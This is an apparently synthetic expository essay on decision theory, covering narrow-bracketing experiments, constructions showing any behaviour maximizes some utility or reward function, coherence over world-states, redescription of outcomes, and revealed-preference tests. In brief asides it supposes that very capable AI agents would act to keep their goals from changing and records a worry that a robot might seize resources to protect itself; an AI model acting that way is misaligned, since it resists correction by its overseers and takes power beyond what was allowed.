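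The theorem is that we can always get a narrow bracketer to choose a dominated combination if her risk premium for some gamble changes when we add a fixed sum to all its outcomes. We offer her a choice between the gamble and a certain amount, once with the fixed sum added and once without. The certain amount is slightly more than the gamble is worth to her where her premium is high, and slightly less where it is low, so she takes the certain amount in the first case and the gamble in the second. If she had reversed both choices, she would have kept the same risk and gained almost the whole difference between the premiums. Tversky and Kahneman used the same construction, since option B in their original problem is option D with $1,000 added.

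The proof assumes that her preferences are complete, that she prefers more money to less, and that every gamble is worth some certain amount to her. It doesn't assume that she maximizes expected utility, so it also covers many of the alternatives that economists have proposed. Rabin and Weizsäcker extend the result to someone who partly considers her decisions together, maximizing a weighted average of her expected utility from the total and her expected utilities from the separate decisions. Unless her risk premiums are constant, they can find a dominated pair that she would choose even if the separate decisions have very little weight.

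The theorem shows that a bad pair of offers exists. Rabin and Weizsäcker don't claim to know how often people meet such pairs outside the laboratory, or whether anyone could make a living by arranging them.

### The exception

A narrow bracketer is safe from this construction if adding a fixed sum to a gamble never changes her risk premium. This property is called constant absolute risk aversion. Among people who maximize expected utility and dislike risk, only those with an exponential utility function have it:

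u(x) = −e^(−rx), where a larger r means more caution.

Suppose such a person faces two independent gambles, X and Y. Her expected utility from the total is

E[u(X + Y)] = −E[e^(−r(X + Y))] = −E[e^(−rX) × e^(−rY)].

The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so this equals

−E[e^(−rX)] × E[e^(−rY)].

E[e^(−rX)] and E[e^(−rY)] are both positive, and she wants their product to be as small as possible, so she minimizes each one, whatever the other gamble is. She would choose the same gambles if she considered each decision by itself, because her expected utility from X alone is −E[e^(−rX)], and likewise for Y. She therefore never chooses a dominated pair of independent gambles. The same is true of a risk-neutral person, who maximizes the expected amount of money.

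We can also express this in dollars. The certain amount that is worth as much to her as X is

CE(X) = −(1/r) × ln E[e^(−rX)].

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y). The dollar values of her gambles are therefore additive, and regrouping the shopper's choices would have made no difference under the same condition. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, prove a general version of this result that covers work and consumer goods as well as gambles. If value can be measured in a good such as money, and some continuity assumptions hold, a person's choices can never reveal whether she brackets narrowly or broadly if and only if the values of her options add up in this way.

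The derivation depends on the gambles being independent. Suppose r is 0.01 per dollar, and the person owns one ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. Each ticket alone is worth just under $38 to her. If she considers them separately, she will sell each for $38 and receive $76, although together they were certain to pay $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker connect this to a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which implies that we can lead any narrow bracketer who isn't neutral about risk into a dominated combination with related gambles.

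Few people are likely to qualify for the exception. Rabin and Weizsäcker say economists widely agree that constant absolute risk aversion isn't the best description of people's preferences, and laboratory evidence suggests that people become less averse to a given risk as the amounts increase. But they warn that researchers usually assume narrow bracketing when they interpret such evidence, by ignoring the money people have outside the experiment.

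### Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's problem with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. In the small-stakes version, the sure gain was £2.40, the sure loss was £7.50, and the largest gain or loss was £10. Participants learned a day in advance that they would receive £22 for attending, so that a loss would feel like losing their own money.

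| Stakes and presentation | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 53 | 28% |
| Small, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Large, hypothetical (100 times as much) | 48 | 54% |
| Small, real, shown as four combined gambles | 45 | 0% |

Paying people for their choices made no significant difference, but showing them the combined gambles eliminated the mistake. The 28 per cent probably did care about the 10 pence, because people who saw the totals avoided A and D.

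They also surveyed a representative panel of American households about hypothetical choices, with amounts from a loss of $1,550 to a gain of $2,500, and analysed the answers of 1,130 respondents. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, 66 per cent chose the dominated combination, A and D, when they saw two separate decisions, and 6 per cent did when they saw the four combinations. In a new problem with coin tosses, where the dominated combination cost people $75 on average, showing the four combinations reduced the share who chose it from 40 to 3 per cent.

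In another of their problems, respondents could accept or refuse an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500, then chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and accepting the second gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. Accepting the first gamble and taking the certain loss is better, because it gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. About half the respondents chose the dominated pair when they saw the decisions separately, and 29 per cent still chose it when they saw the combined outcomes. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation. Narrow bracketing can't explain why people chose a dominated gamble when the outcomes were already combined, so some of the mistakes in the separate version may also have had another cause.

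To estimate how many people bracket narrowly, they fitted a statistical model to the survey. It described the choices best if 89 per cent of people did so. The model assumes that everyone has the same preferences, which is surely false. But they also compared two groups of respondents who had the same 16 possible combinations, split into decisions differently. This comparison showed that even if preferences varied freely from person to person, broad bracketers who wanted more money could account for at most a third of these choices. Respondents who were good at mathematics did not choose dominated pairs significantly less often than the rest.

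### Testing for narrow and broad bracketing separately

Someone who chooses A and D can't be a broad bracketer who wants more money. But we can't tell from this problem how everyone else brackets. As Ellis and Freeman point out, each of the four possible pairs fits some increasing utility function if we evaluate the decisions separately, so no answer could count against narrow bracketing.

They therefore designed experiments whose results could contradict either theory. Each subject made five decisions, some of which had two parts, and the payoff from a decision depended only on the total from its parts. Some parts appeared in more than one decision, and a narrow bracketer should make the same choice in a repeated part every time. A broad bracketer should choose consistently among the available totals, and should never choose a total when another available total has at least as much of everything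 and more of something.

Ellis and Freeman also prove that some increasing utility function fits a subject's choices if and only if the preferences those choices reveal, together with a preference for more of each good, contain no cycle. They run this test on the same behaviour with two different choice units, looking for cycles among the parts to test for narrow bracketing and among the totals to test for broad bracketing.

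In their shopping experiment, subjects bought imaginary apples and oranges and received, in dollars,

0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)².

In one part of a decision, participants had 8 tokens, and apples cost 2 tokens and oranges 1. In the other part they had 24 tokens, and both fruits cost 2. A narrow bracketer maximizes her payoff in each part separately, so she buys 1 apple and 6 oranges in the first part and 6 of each in the second, for a total of 7 apples and 12 oranges. Oranges are cheaper in the first part, so she could have bought 8 oranges there, and 8 apples and 4 oranges in the second part, for a total of 8 apples and 12 oranges. Her total is therefore dominated for anyone who wants more of both fruits. The best total is 10 of each, which pays $16, while hers pays about $14.93.

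In the other two experiments, subjects invested in risky assets or divided money between two strangers. All three experiments were run with students at two Canadian laboratories, with about 100 subjects in each. In the published version, Ellis and Freeman (2024) report that 40 to 43 per cent of subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 per cent with broad bracketing. These figures allow for small errors, so many people fitted neither theory even approximately.

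Ellis and Freeman also tested for partial bracketing, in which a person gives some weight to the separate parts and some to the total. This theory is compatible with far more behaviour. In the risk experiment there were about 63 million possible sets of answers, of which narrow bracketing allowed 6 and partial bracketing 35,797, if we assume that subjects treated the two equally likely states alike and made no errors. Ellis and Freeman therefore gave a theory less credit for fitting someone if it would also have fitted many other sets of answers. They then matched each subject to the theory with the best score:

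| Experiment | Narrow | Broad | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Dividing money | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

Over all three, narrow bracketing described 74 per cent of subjects best, broad bracketing 13 per cent and partial bracketing 6 per cent.

If we treat each part of a decision as a separate choice, we can misjudge the broad bracketers. In the part of the shopping decision with cheap oranges, they seem to have lost $1.20 on average, compared with $0.22 for the narrow bracketers. Over both parts, the broad bracketers lost only $0.29 and the narrow bracketers $1.41. Similarly, in one part of a decision about dividing money, all the broad bracketers gave one stranger $14 and the other $2, which makes them look indifferent to fairness. But in the other part they gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so each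 received $14 in total.

### Do narrow bracketers have a utility function?

Someone who passes Ellis and Freeman's test for narrow bracketing has a utility function over the results of single parts. That function fits all her choices in the experiment and would help us predict her next ones. If she also fails the test for broad bracketing, no increasing function over the totals fits her choices. So we need some reason to prefer one choice unit to the other.

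One reason to prefer the larger unit is that people seem to want what the totals provide. The imaginary fruit in the shopping experiment had no value apart from the payment, and the payment depended only on the total. A utility function over the fruit in one part may predict what a subject buys, but it seems more natural to say that she wants money and uses a poor method of getting it.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann tested whether saving the effort of adding things up could justify taking decisions one at a time. They had online workers decode letters into numbers. Some workers saw total amounts, such as 15 sequences for $6 or 30 for $7. Others had to do 15 sequences for $2 anyway, and chose between no extra work for another $4 and 15 extra sequences for another $5. The totals were the same, but in one scenario the workers who saw totals wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 sequences,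 while those who saw only the extra work wanted $2.07. The second group only had to add 15 sequences and $2 to each option to work out the totals, so Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that saving effort can't justify their choices.

Some people bracket narrowly even after looking at both parts of a decision. In an online version of the risk experiment, Ellis and Freeman recorded which parts people opened before making their final choices. Of the 28 people who opened both parts in both two-part decisions, 21 still bracketed narrowly. Telling people to examine both parts first made them more likely to open both, but had no significant effect on how they bracketed.

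All this suggests that many narrow bracketers are making a mistake, but their choices alone don't prove it. The utility function we attribute to them depends on what we assume they count as one choice. Turning down a small but favourable gamble implies only slight caution if someone considers the gamble by itself, but extreme caution if she considers it together with everything she owns, because it hardly changes her total wealth.

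Even the choice of A and D fits more than one explanation. A person may want as much money as possible and forget to add up the amounts. Or she may care about each gain and loss separately, with a utility of

v(result of the first decision) + v(result of the second decision),

where v is the square-root function from before. This function increases with both results, and A and D maximizes its expected value. She then passes the test even if the pair counts as one choice, because the outcome is now a list of two results instead of their total. It doesn't refute this explanation that people choose B and C when they see the combined gambles, since in that version there is only one result to care about.

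Rabin and Weizsäcker consider the related but more plausible idea that people care about gains and losses as news about what they will be able to afford. This might justify evaluating risks separately if the news arrived at different times. But the gambles in their experiment were settled together, so they call the choices errors unless people have preferences "even nuttier" than the ones economists have proposed. To investigate further, we could show someone who chose A and D what her choices add up to and offer her B and C instead. If she swaps, she probably cares about the total. If she understands the arithmetic and still refuses, that would be some evidence that the separate results matter to her.

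## Can outcomes be described so finely that no behaviour is ever dominated?

In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, someone who took the sure gain and gambled on the loss failed the test when the outcome was her total, but passed when the outcome was a list of her two results. The pair counted as one choice both times, and only the description of the outcome changed. The list is a finer description because many different lists add up to the same total.

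In the same way, we can leave the choice unit alone and rescue any behaviour by changing which results count as the same.

Take the pizza eater, who paid a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple and then made two free swaps that brought him back to mushroom. When an outcome was a slice and an amount of money, no utility function that increases with money fitted his swaps. Suppose we still treat each swap as a separate choice, but include in the outcome how many swaps he has made. The function

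u = (number of swaps) + 0.01 × (number of pennies)

now fits, because each swap adds 1 and the penny he paid costs him only 0.01. This function increases with money, so he passes even if the tester insists that more money is better. That requirement only ranks outcomes that are alike in everything except money, and the eater never had to choose between two such outcomes.

### A utility function for any behaviour

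Shah's post, which argues that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, gives a general recipe. It borrows the word "policy" from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which agents learn from rewards. A policy is a plan that specifies the agent's next action after every possible history, and a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For any policy at all, define

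U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

and let the agent's total utility be the sum over all its steps.

The policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most any step offers. A policy that departs from this one gets 0 at that step and can't make up the loss later, so it does worse. (If there are infinitely many steps, both sums are infinite, and we have to give later steps less weight before we can compare them.) The pizza eater gets 3 for accepting all three swaps and at most 2 for doing anything else. If he had refused all three, we would have written down a different U, and refusing would have scored 3.

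The policy passes the dominance test under this utility function because it gets the highest possible utility in every state of the world, so no alternative, randomized or not, does better in any state. The result is the same whatever counts as one choice, because each action is the best at its own step and the whole policy has the highest total. If the admissible class contains every function of this kind, no policy can fail the test.

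*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a similar result for environments in which a policy depends only on the agent's current situation. The proof assigns a reward of 0 to any action the policy sometimes takes in that situation, and −1 to any other. The reward therefore needs to depend only on the agent's current situation and action, not on the distant past.

If the policy never randomizes, it is the only one that maximizes this reward. If it tosses a coin between left and right, always going left also maximizes the reward, so we can't infer from the reward function that the agent tosses a coin.

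The paper also shows that reward functions can't represent every ranking of policies. In a small environment with four policies that don't randomize, only six of the paper's twelve strict rankings correspond to any reward function. An observer who knew how an agent ranked all four policies could therefore sometimes rule out every reward function, but the agent's behaviour shows only which policy it follows.

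### What if an episode can end early?

Shah says that an earlier paper had already given the construction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training AI systems on a reward function learned from a user's feedback. To show that a suitable reward function exists, it defines H as the set of histories in which the system behaves as it should. The reward function then gives the system a reward at regular intervals, but only while its history belongs to H.

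One of the paper's co-authors pointed out in a comment that this differs slightly from Shah's formula. Suppose a policy takes two actions, and the second ends the episode. Under Shah's formula, the policy gets 2. An agent that refuses the second action gets 1 for the first step and 0 for the refusal, but the episode continues. If there are eight more steps, the agent can get 1 at each by doing what the policy would have done there, for a total of 9, so the original policy does not maximize U.

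We can fix this by giving the agent 0 at every step after it departs from the policy. The agent that keeps the episode going then gets only 1, while the policy still gets 2. Shah replied that the original formula assumed episodes that never end, for which both versions work. Rewards of 0 and −1 also avoid the problem, since a longer episode then brings no extra reward.

Leike and colleagues welcomed the construction because it meant that some reward function would produce the behaviour the user wants. They add that this is true only in theory, because in practice the system must be able to represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases.

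Shah uses the construction to show how little we learn from knowing that a utility function exists. We need to know the whole policy before we can write down U, so U can't help us predict what the agent will do. One of Shah's examples is a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator. A commenter worried that a robot trying to twitch as much as possible might seize resources to protect itself from breaking down. Shah answered that this robot isn't trying to maximize its twitching. If it broke down, we would say that U had assigned a 1 to breaking down at that moment.

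### Momentary states and whole histories

A natural response is to attach utility only to the state of the world, and to leave out the agent's actions and its past. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers whether this would save the test. He begins by observing that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to preferences at a single time, among outcomes of which only one can happen. Behaviour is spread out over time, so before applying the axioms to it we have to say what the outcomes of successive choices are. He considers two definitions:

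- **World-states.** An outcome is a snapshot of the world at one instant. An agent is coherent if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total from then on.
- **World-trajectories.** An outcome is the whole history of the world from beginning to end.

In his example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are trajectories, she has done nothing odd, because she prefers histories in which she makes a round trip. By the same reasoning, no choice she makes could ever count as incoherent.

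If outcomes are states, let v be the value of being in a city with a certain amount of money, including whatever she can expect from there. If she started with an amount m and could have stayed where she was each time, her three choices chain together as the pizza swaps did, and imply

v(San Francisco, m − $150) ≥ v(San Francisco, m).

This is impossible if she values money, which in the example stands for anything she might care about. Since Yudkowsky uses this kind of journey as an example of incoherence, Ngo concludes that Yudkowsky can't have trajectories in mind.

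But Ngo knows of no theorem that requires utility to attach to states, and many reasonable goals depend on more than a single state. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single state could show whether she succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or false. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting virtuously also seem to care about more than the state they end up in.

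Ordinary travel is another example. AI Impacts, a research group, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger because she paid to end up back at home. The passenger isn't worried, because she wanted the trip.

The theorems also don't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time, so the traveller might have changed her mind about San Francisco on the way. Ngo is willing to ignore this possibility for very capable agents, which would have good reason to prevent their goals from changing.

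His most damaging point is that the traveller never returns to the same state. She may be sunburned, she is certainly a little older, and she remembers the journey. If a snapshot includes these facts, the inequality becomes

v(San Francisco after the trip, m − $150) ≥ v(San Francisco before the trip, m),

which contradicts nothing. So world-states are no more restrictive than trajectories if we describe them in full.

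We normally call someone inconsistent if he refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. This ignores a difference between the two offers, since only the second would leave him with both an ice cream and the memory of having refused one. No theorem prevents an agent from caring a great deal about that memory. Sometimes the memory should matter, since an agent that goes to a worse place and comes back may have learned something valuable.

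To tell whether behaviour is dominated, we would have to group states by the features that people consider important, leaving out those that take time to unfold. Ngo thinks the usual arguments for coherence no longer apply once we do this. He would stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about how goal-directed an agent is, which is more openly subjective.

He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's general argument. His doubt does little to weaken the argument about never returning to the same state, because that argument depends only on whether two slightly different states may have different values, not on the exact definition of coherence over states.

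### Choices that depend on the menu

Philosophers and economists had met the same difficulty in choices that involve no travelling and hardly any history. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1993. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one you leave. On three occasions, you choose as follows:

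| Offered | You take | You leave |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and big apple | Big apple | Orange |
| Orange and small apple | Orange | Small apple |
| Small apple and big apple | Small apple | Big apple |

You like big apples best, but you think it rude to take the bigger of two apples. If an outcome is just the fruit you eat, your choices form a cycle and no strict ranking of the three fruits fits them. Sen responds that the description of the outcome should mention politeness.

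We could describe the outcomes more finely in at least two ways. One is to distinguish taking the big apple politely from taking it rudely. If we assign 3 to the big apple taken politely, 2 to the orange, 1 to the small apple and 0 to the big apple taken rudely, all three choices fit. You can still fail under this description. If your friend has already eaten and wants neither apple, taking the big one is no longer rude, so taking the small one would be a mistake.

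We could instead count the fruit you leave behind as part of the outcome. The three choices then involve six different outcomes, none of which appears twice, so any set of choices from these menus would be consistent. Both descriptions make your choices consistent, but only the first uses politeness to explain them. To prefer it, the tester has to know something about your manners that isn't in the record of what you took.

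The philosopher John Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing to go would be cowardly. If we distinguish between staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice, his preferences no longer form a cycle:

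home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home as a coward.

Maurice has a sensible explanation, but the redescription works just as well without one. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the general scheme. If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, we can split A in two and write

A when the alternative is B > B > C > A when the alternative is C.

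Filipović applies this to Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of peculiar feelings about each pairing. If we count Fiat offered alongside Renault and Fiat offered alongside Volkswagen as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

The economist Paul Anand has argued that we can always redescribe intransitive behaviour as transitive in some such way. Including the alternatives in each outcome's description isn't always enough, because someone might strictly prefer A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday, with the same alternatives on both days. But if we also include the date, or the whole history as Shah does, no two choices involve the same outcomes.

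If we accept Anand's argument and allow every redescription of outcomes, the test still relies only on behaviour, but nobody can fail it. An observer who finds a cycle has learned only that it exists under one description, and the agent can always offer another under which there is no cycle.

### Distinctions that can justify a preference

Broome's solution is to allow a distinction between outcomes only if it could justify preferring one to the other. His book *Weighing Goods* (1991) offers two versions of this rule. Under the first, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Under the second, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way.

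These rules correspond to two separate parts of the dominance test. The first restricts the outcome description. If Herb's two kinds of Fiat shares don't differ in a way that matters, they are a single outcome and his cycle is back. The second keeps the four outcomes but restricts the admissible class to functions with

u(Fiat when the alternative is Renault) = u(Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen).

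A function that fits Herb's choices would have to make the first of these strictly greater than the second, so no function fits and Herb fails again. Broome regards the two rules as nearly equivalent.

Maurice passes if refusing to go mountaineering is cowardly, because cowardice makes staying at home worse. Filipović gives him a different reason. If Maurice stayed at home, he would spend the day watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It isn't clear whether this feeling justifies treating the two days at home as different outcomes. If it does, Herb's hatred of certain pairings seems to justify distinguishing his outcomes too. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him.

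So the tester needs a view on which preferences are rational, and can't get it from watching the agent. As *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out, Broome's rule depends on a substantive theory of rationality. This is a serious problem for the dominance test, which was supposed to catch agents doing worse by their own standards. Under Broome's rule, an agent can fail because it cares about a difference the tester thinks it shouldn't.

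Broome was arguing against moderate followers of David Hume, not trying to save a test of behaviour. Hume thought it not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. His moderate followers hold that no single preference is irrational, but that a set of preferences can be irrational if they are inconsistent with one another. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) argues that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". Unless reason requires indifference between some outcomes, the paper argues, consistency places no limits on preferences between things a person could actually choose. But if reason does require this, it forbids some preferences taken by themselves, which a Humean can't accept.

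### Asking the agent what she was distinguishing

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, agrees that fine distinctions threaten to make the axioms trivial, which he thinks would leave decision theory with no advice to give. Telling someone to maximize expected utility doesn't help, because if she breaks the axioms she has no utility function to maximize, and if she obeys them she already maximizes expected utility. The useful advice is to obey the axioms, but this is only advice if the axioms rule something out.

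He also argues that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour alone. If someone chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, and then Z over X, the Y they refused and the Y they later took were available at different times, and probably differed in other ways too. This is close to Ngo's point about San Francisco.

Dreier proposes asking whether Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about what it means to turn down the mountains. If he does, we should treat the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes. If he hasn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or has noticed but doesn't care, his preferences are irrational.

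Once Maurice has made the distinction, transitivity still requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering, because he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because whenever he can go mountaineering, staying at home is cowardly. Dreier calls such a preference non-practical. Maurice can still imagine the comparison, and if he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home without cowardice, his preferences are intransitive.

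Unlike Broome's rule, this leaves the standard to the agent, but it relies on a preference that no choice could ever reveal, so the tester has to take Maurice's word for it. That may be reasonable with someone who is honest and knows his own mind. It is much less useful for an agent that can't answer, or for the hospital administrator whose spending was consistent with a price for a life, although he may never have had one in mind.

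Mamou doubts that Dreier's question identifies the right people. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even better. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so when those are her two options, she stays. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, yet nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer home to the mountains if cowardice were not an issue. In her case, we need to divide Rome into two outcomes, according to whether she could have stayed at home.

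We could instead ask Mauricette whether she would prefer a trip to Rome without homesickness to staying at home. But to know what to ask, we must first know where she draws the distinction. Otherwise we would have to ask about every such comparison, and Mamou thinks it implausible that people must consider all these impossible choices before they can count as rational.

Filipović objects that Dreier's test is too lenient, because Herb could pass it. Herb likes Fiat shares when they come paired with Renault, so he may well say that he would prefer those shares to Volkswagen's. His answers would then be transitive, and he certainly cares about the pairings. Dreier's questions would catch people who hadn't thought about their preferences, but not people who had thought about them and kept bizarre ones.

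### Leaving the description to the agent

Mamou places these problems outside decision theory, which assumes that the description of the outcomes already contains everything relevant to the agent and provides no way to judge whether that description is good. Savage and Arrow made similar demands, and Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, reaches the same requirement by treating preferences as what determines an agent's choices. We would then settle the description before applying transitivity, so nobody could explain away a violation by inventing distinctions afterwards. Mamou wants to use a separate theory of how agents represent their options to determine what the description should be.

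This would help with an agent whose view of its options we knew in advance. If Alice told us before trading fruit that she cared only about how many apples and oranges she had, she couldn't later explain her trades by saying she enjoyed bartering. But the tester again needs to know how the agent sees its options, and can't learn that from the agent's trades alone.

Filipović adds that the rule is too lenient even when we do know. Herb's description would include the pairings, because they matter to him. His interests determine both what counts as a separate outcome and how he ranks it. Whenever he ranks Fiat in two different places, he has some reason, and that reason also justifies counting Fiat as two outcomes.

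Instead, Filipović suggests that we stop making finer distinctions and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. We could then require it of Herb when he invests for a return, and excuse Maurice when he plans a holiday. The tester would have to decide which domain a choice belongs to before drawing any conclusion from it, which again takes more than a record of behaviour. Money pumps wouldn't settle the matter either because, as Filipović notes, they support transitivity only if outcomes should be described by the goods that people exchange. That seems right for shares, since a Fiat share sells for the same price whatever Herb turned down to get it, but wrong for an evening at home, which Maurice can't sell and which is worse for him if he spends it feeling like a coward.

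## What restrictions make it possible for an agent to fail the test?

Herb could explain away his circular preferences because nothing limited how finely he could describe his shares. If we allow every utility function and every description of outcomes, any agent can do the same, as Shah's construction showed. The claim that an agent has a utility function has content only if some possible behaviour would refute it, and the more behaviours would refute it, the more content it has.

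Economists have worked out how to measure this, mostly by studying shopping. If we know the prices a shopper faced and how much she spent, we can calculate what else she could have bought.

### Revealed preference

Suppose a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another. Economists say she has revealed that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second basket was cheaper, she could have bought it and had money left for a little more of everything. So if she always prefers more, she likes the first basket strictly better.

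In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond traces this idea to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. Samuelson overlooked some difficulties with three or more goods, which Hendrik Houthakker helped resolve in 1950. In 1967, Sydney Afriat found a way to test a finite list of purchases.

The test checks a condition that economists now call the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It prohibits cycles. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket A to basket B, then the shopper must not have bought B at a time when A was strictly cheaper. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state Afriat's theorem, which is that the following three conditions are equivalent:

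- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some continuous and concave utility function that increases with the quantities fits the purchases.
- We can find a number U for each purchase, and a positive number λ, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of basket i at prices j − cost of basket j at prices j).

Here Uⱼ is the utility of basket j, and λⱼ is the value of an extra dollar when she bought it. The inequality means that basket i can't be better than basket j by more than the value of the extra money it would have cost.

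Requiring utility to increase with quantities makes it possible to fail the test, because it excludes the constant function, which would fit any purchases. Adding a restriction doesn't always make the test harder to pass, though. Requiring concavity as well doesn't, because if any increasing function fits a shopper's purchases, those purchases satisfy GARP, and by the theorem an increasing, concave function fits them too.

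### Two weeks of shopping

To illustrate, suppose a shopper buys rice and beans for two weeks, with prices per kilo:

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | Rice bought | Beans bought | Total spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 kg | 1 kg | $9 | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 kg | 4 kg | $9 | $6 |

First, treat each week as a separate choice, and require the same utility function to fit both. Each week she spent $9 when the other basket would have cost $6. In week 1 she could have bought 2 kilos of rice and 5 of beans for $9, and in week 2 she could have bought 5 of rice and 2 of beans. A function that fits must therefore satisfy

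u(4, 1) ≥ u(2, 5) > u(1, 4) ≥ u(5, 2) > u(4, 1),

which is impossible. Afriat's inequalities give the same result. They require U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁, so each basket would have to be worse than the other.

Now treat the two weeks as one choice, and count rice in week 1 and rice in week 2 as different goods. There is only one observation, a basket of four dated goods, and she passes. For example, her purchases maximize

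u = 8 ln(rice in week 1) + ln(beans in week 1) + ln(rice in week 2) + 8 ln(beans in week 2).

Someone with this function divides her spending in proportion to the weights. She spends $8 on rice and $1 on beans in the first week, and the reverse in the second.

Finally, suppose that both foods keep well and she cares only about her totals, which are 5 kilos of each. If the two weeks count as one choice, she fails again. She could have bought all the beans in week 1 and all the rice in week 2, for $10 instead of $18. Or she could have spent the same $18 and had 9 kilos of each.

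The result of each test depends on what it assumes about her. Testing each week separately assumes that her tastes stay the same and that what she bought in the first week doesn't affect what she wants in the second. The test on totals assumes that she can store food and knew in week 1 what prices would be in week 2. Treating the same food in different weeks as different goods assumes almost nothing, so she would have passed whatever she bought.

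### Would a random shopper pass?

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* traces the standard way of measuring a test's difficulty to Gary Becker. In 1962, Becker considered consumers who choose at random among the baskets that use up their budget. In 1987, Stephen Bronars calculated the probability that such consumers would violate the axioms, which economists call the power of the test.

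When the tester judges each week separately, our shopper fails only if she buys at least 3 kilos of rice in week 1, when she could buy up to 4.5, and at most 3 kilos in week 2, when she could buy up to 9. A shopper who chooses at random has a one in three chance of doing each, so she fails with probability 1/9, which is the power of this test.

| Choice unit and outcome | Our shopper | Chance that a random shopper passes |
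|---|---|---|
| Each week, same tastes | Fails | 8/9 |
| Both weeks, dated goods | Passes | 1 |
| Both weeks, total amounts | Fails | 0 |

The last row has a zero because a shopper passes only if she buys nothing but beans in week 1 or nothing but rice in week 2. Otherwise, she could have had more of both by moving some of her purchases of each to the week when it was cheaper.

In 1991, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by taking the proportion of people whose behaviour fits it and subtracting its area, which is the proportion of all possible behaviour that the theory allows. A theory that allows everything scores zero, even though it fits everyone. If 95 per cent of households pass a test that 94 per cent of random shoppers would pass, the score is 0.01. If 60 per cent pass a test that only 20 per cent of random shoppers would pass, the score is 0.4, and we learn much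 more about the households from the result.

In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, Beatty and Crawford (2010) applied this measure to consumer choice. They worried that when shoppers satisfy the axioms, we can't tell whether economic theory has succeeded or "almost anything goes". Using a large survey of Spanish consumers, they found that taking the test's difficulty into account could radically change how well the theory seems to perform.

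Boccardi criticizes their measure for ignoring how a person's choices affect the chance of catching her in a mistake. In our example, if the shopper had bought only beans in week 1, she would have passed whatever she did in week 2, because her first basket would then have cost $18. Bronars's method would still give the two weeks a power of 1/9.

### Tests that almost everyone passes

A weekly grocery shop involves far more than two goods, which makes GARP easier to satisfy, even though there are more trade-offs to get right. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of observations, the proportion of possible behaviour that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods increases, assuming that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and relative prices keep varying. In one of their examples, about 82 per cent of possible behaviour passes with two goods and about 95 per cent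 with three.

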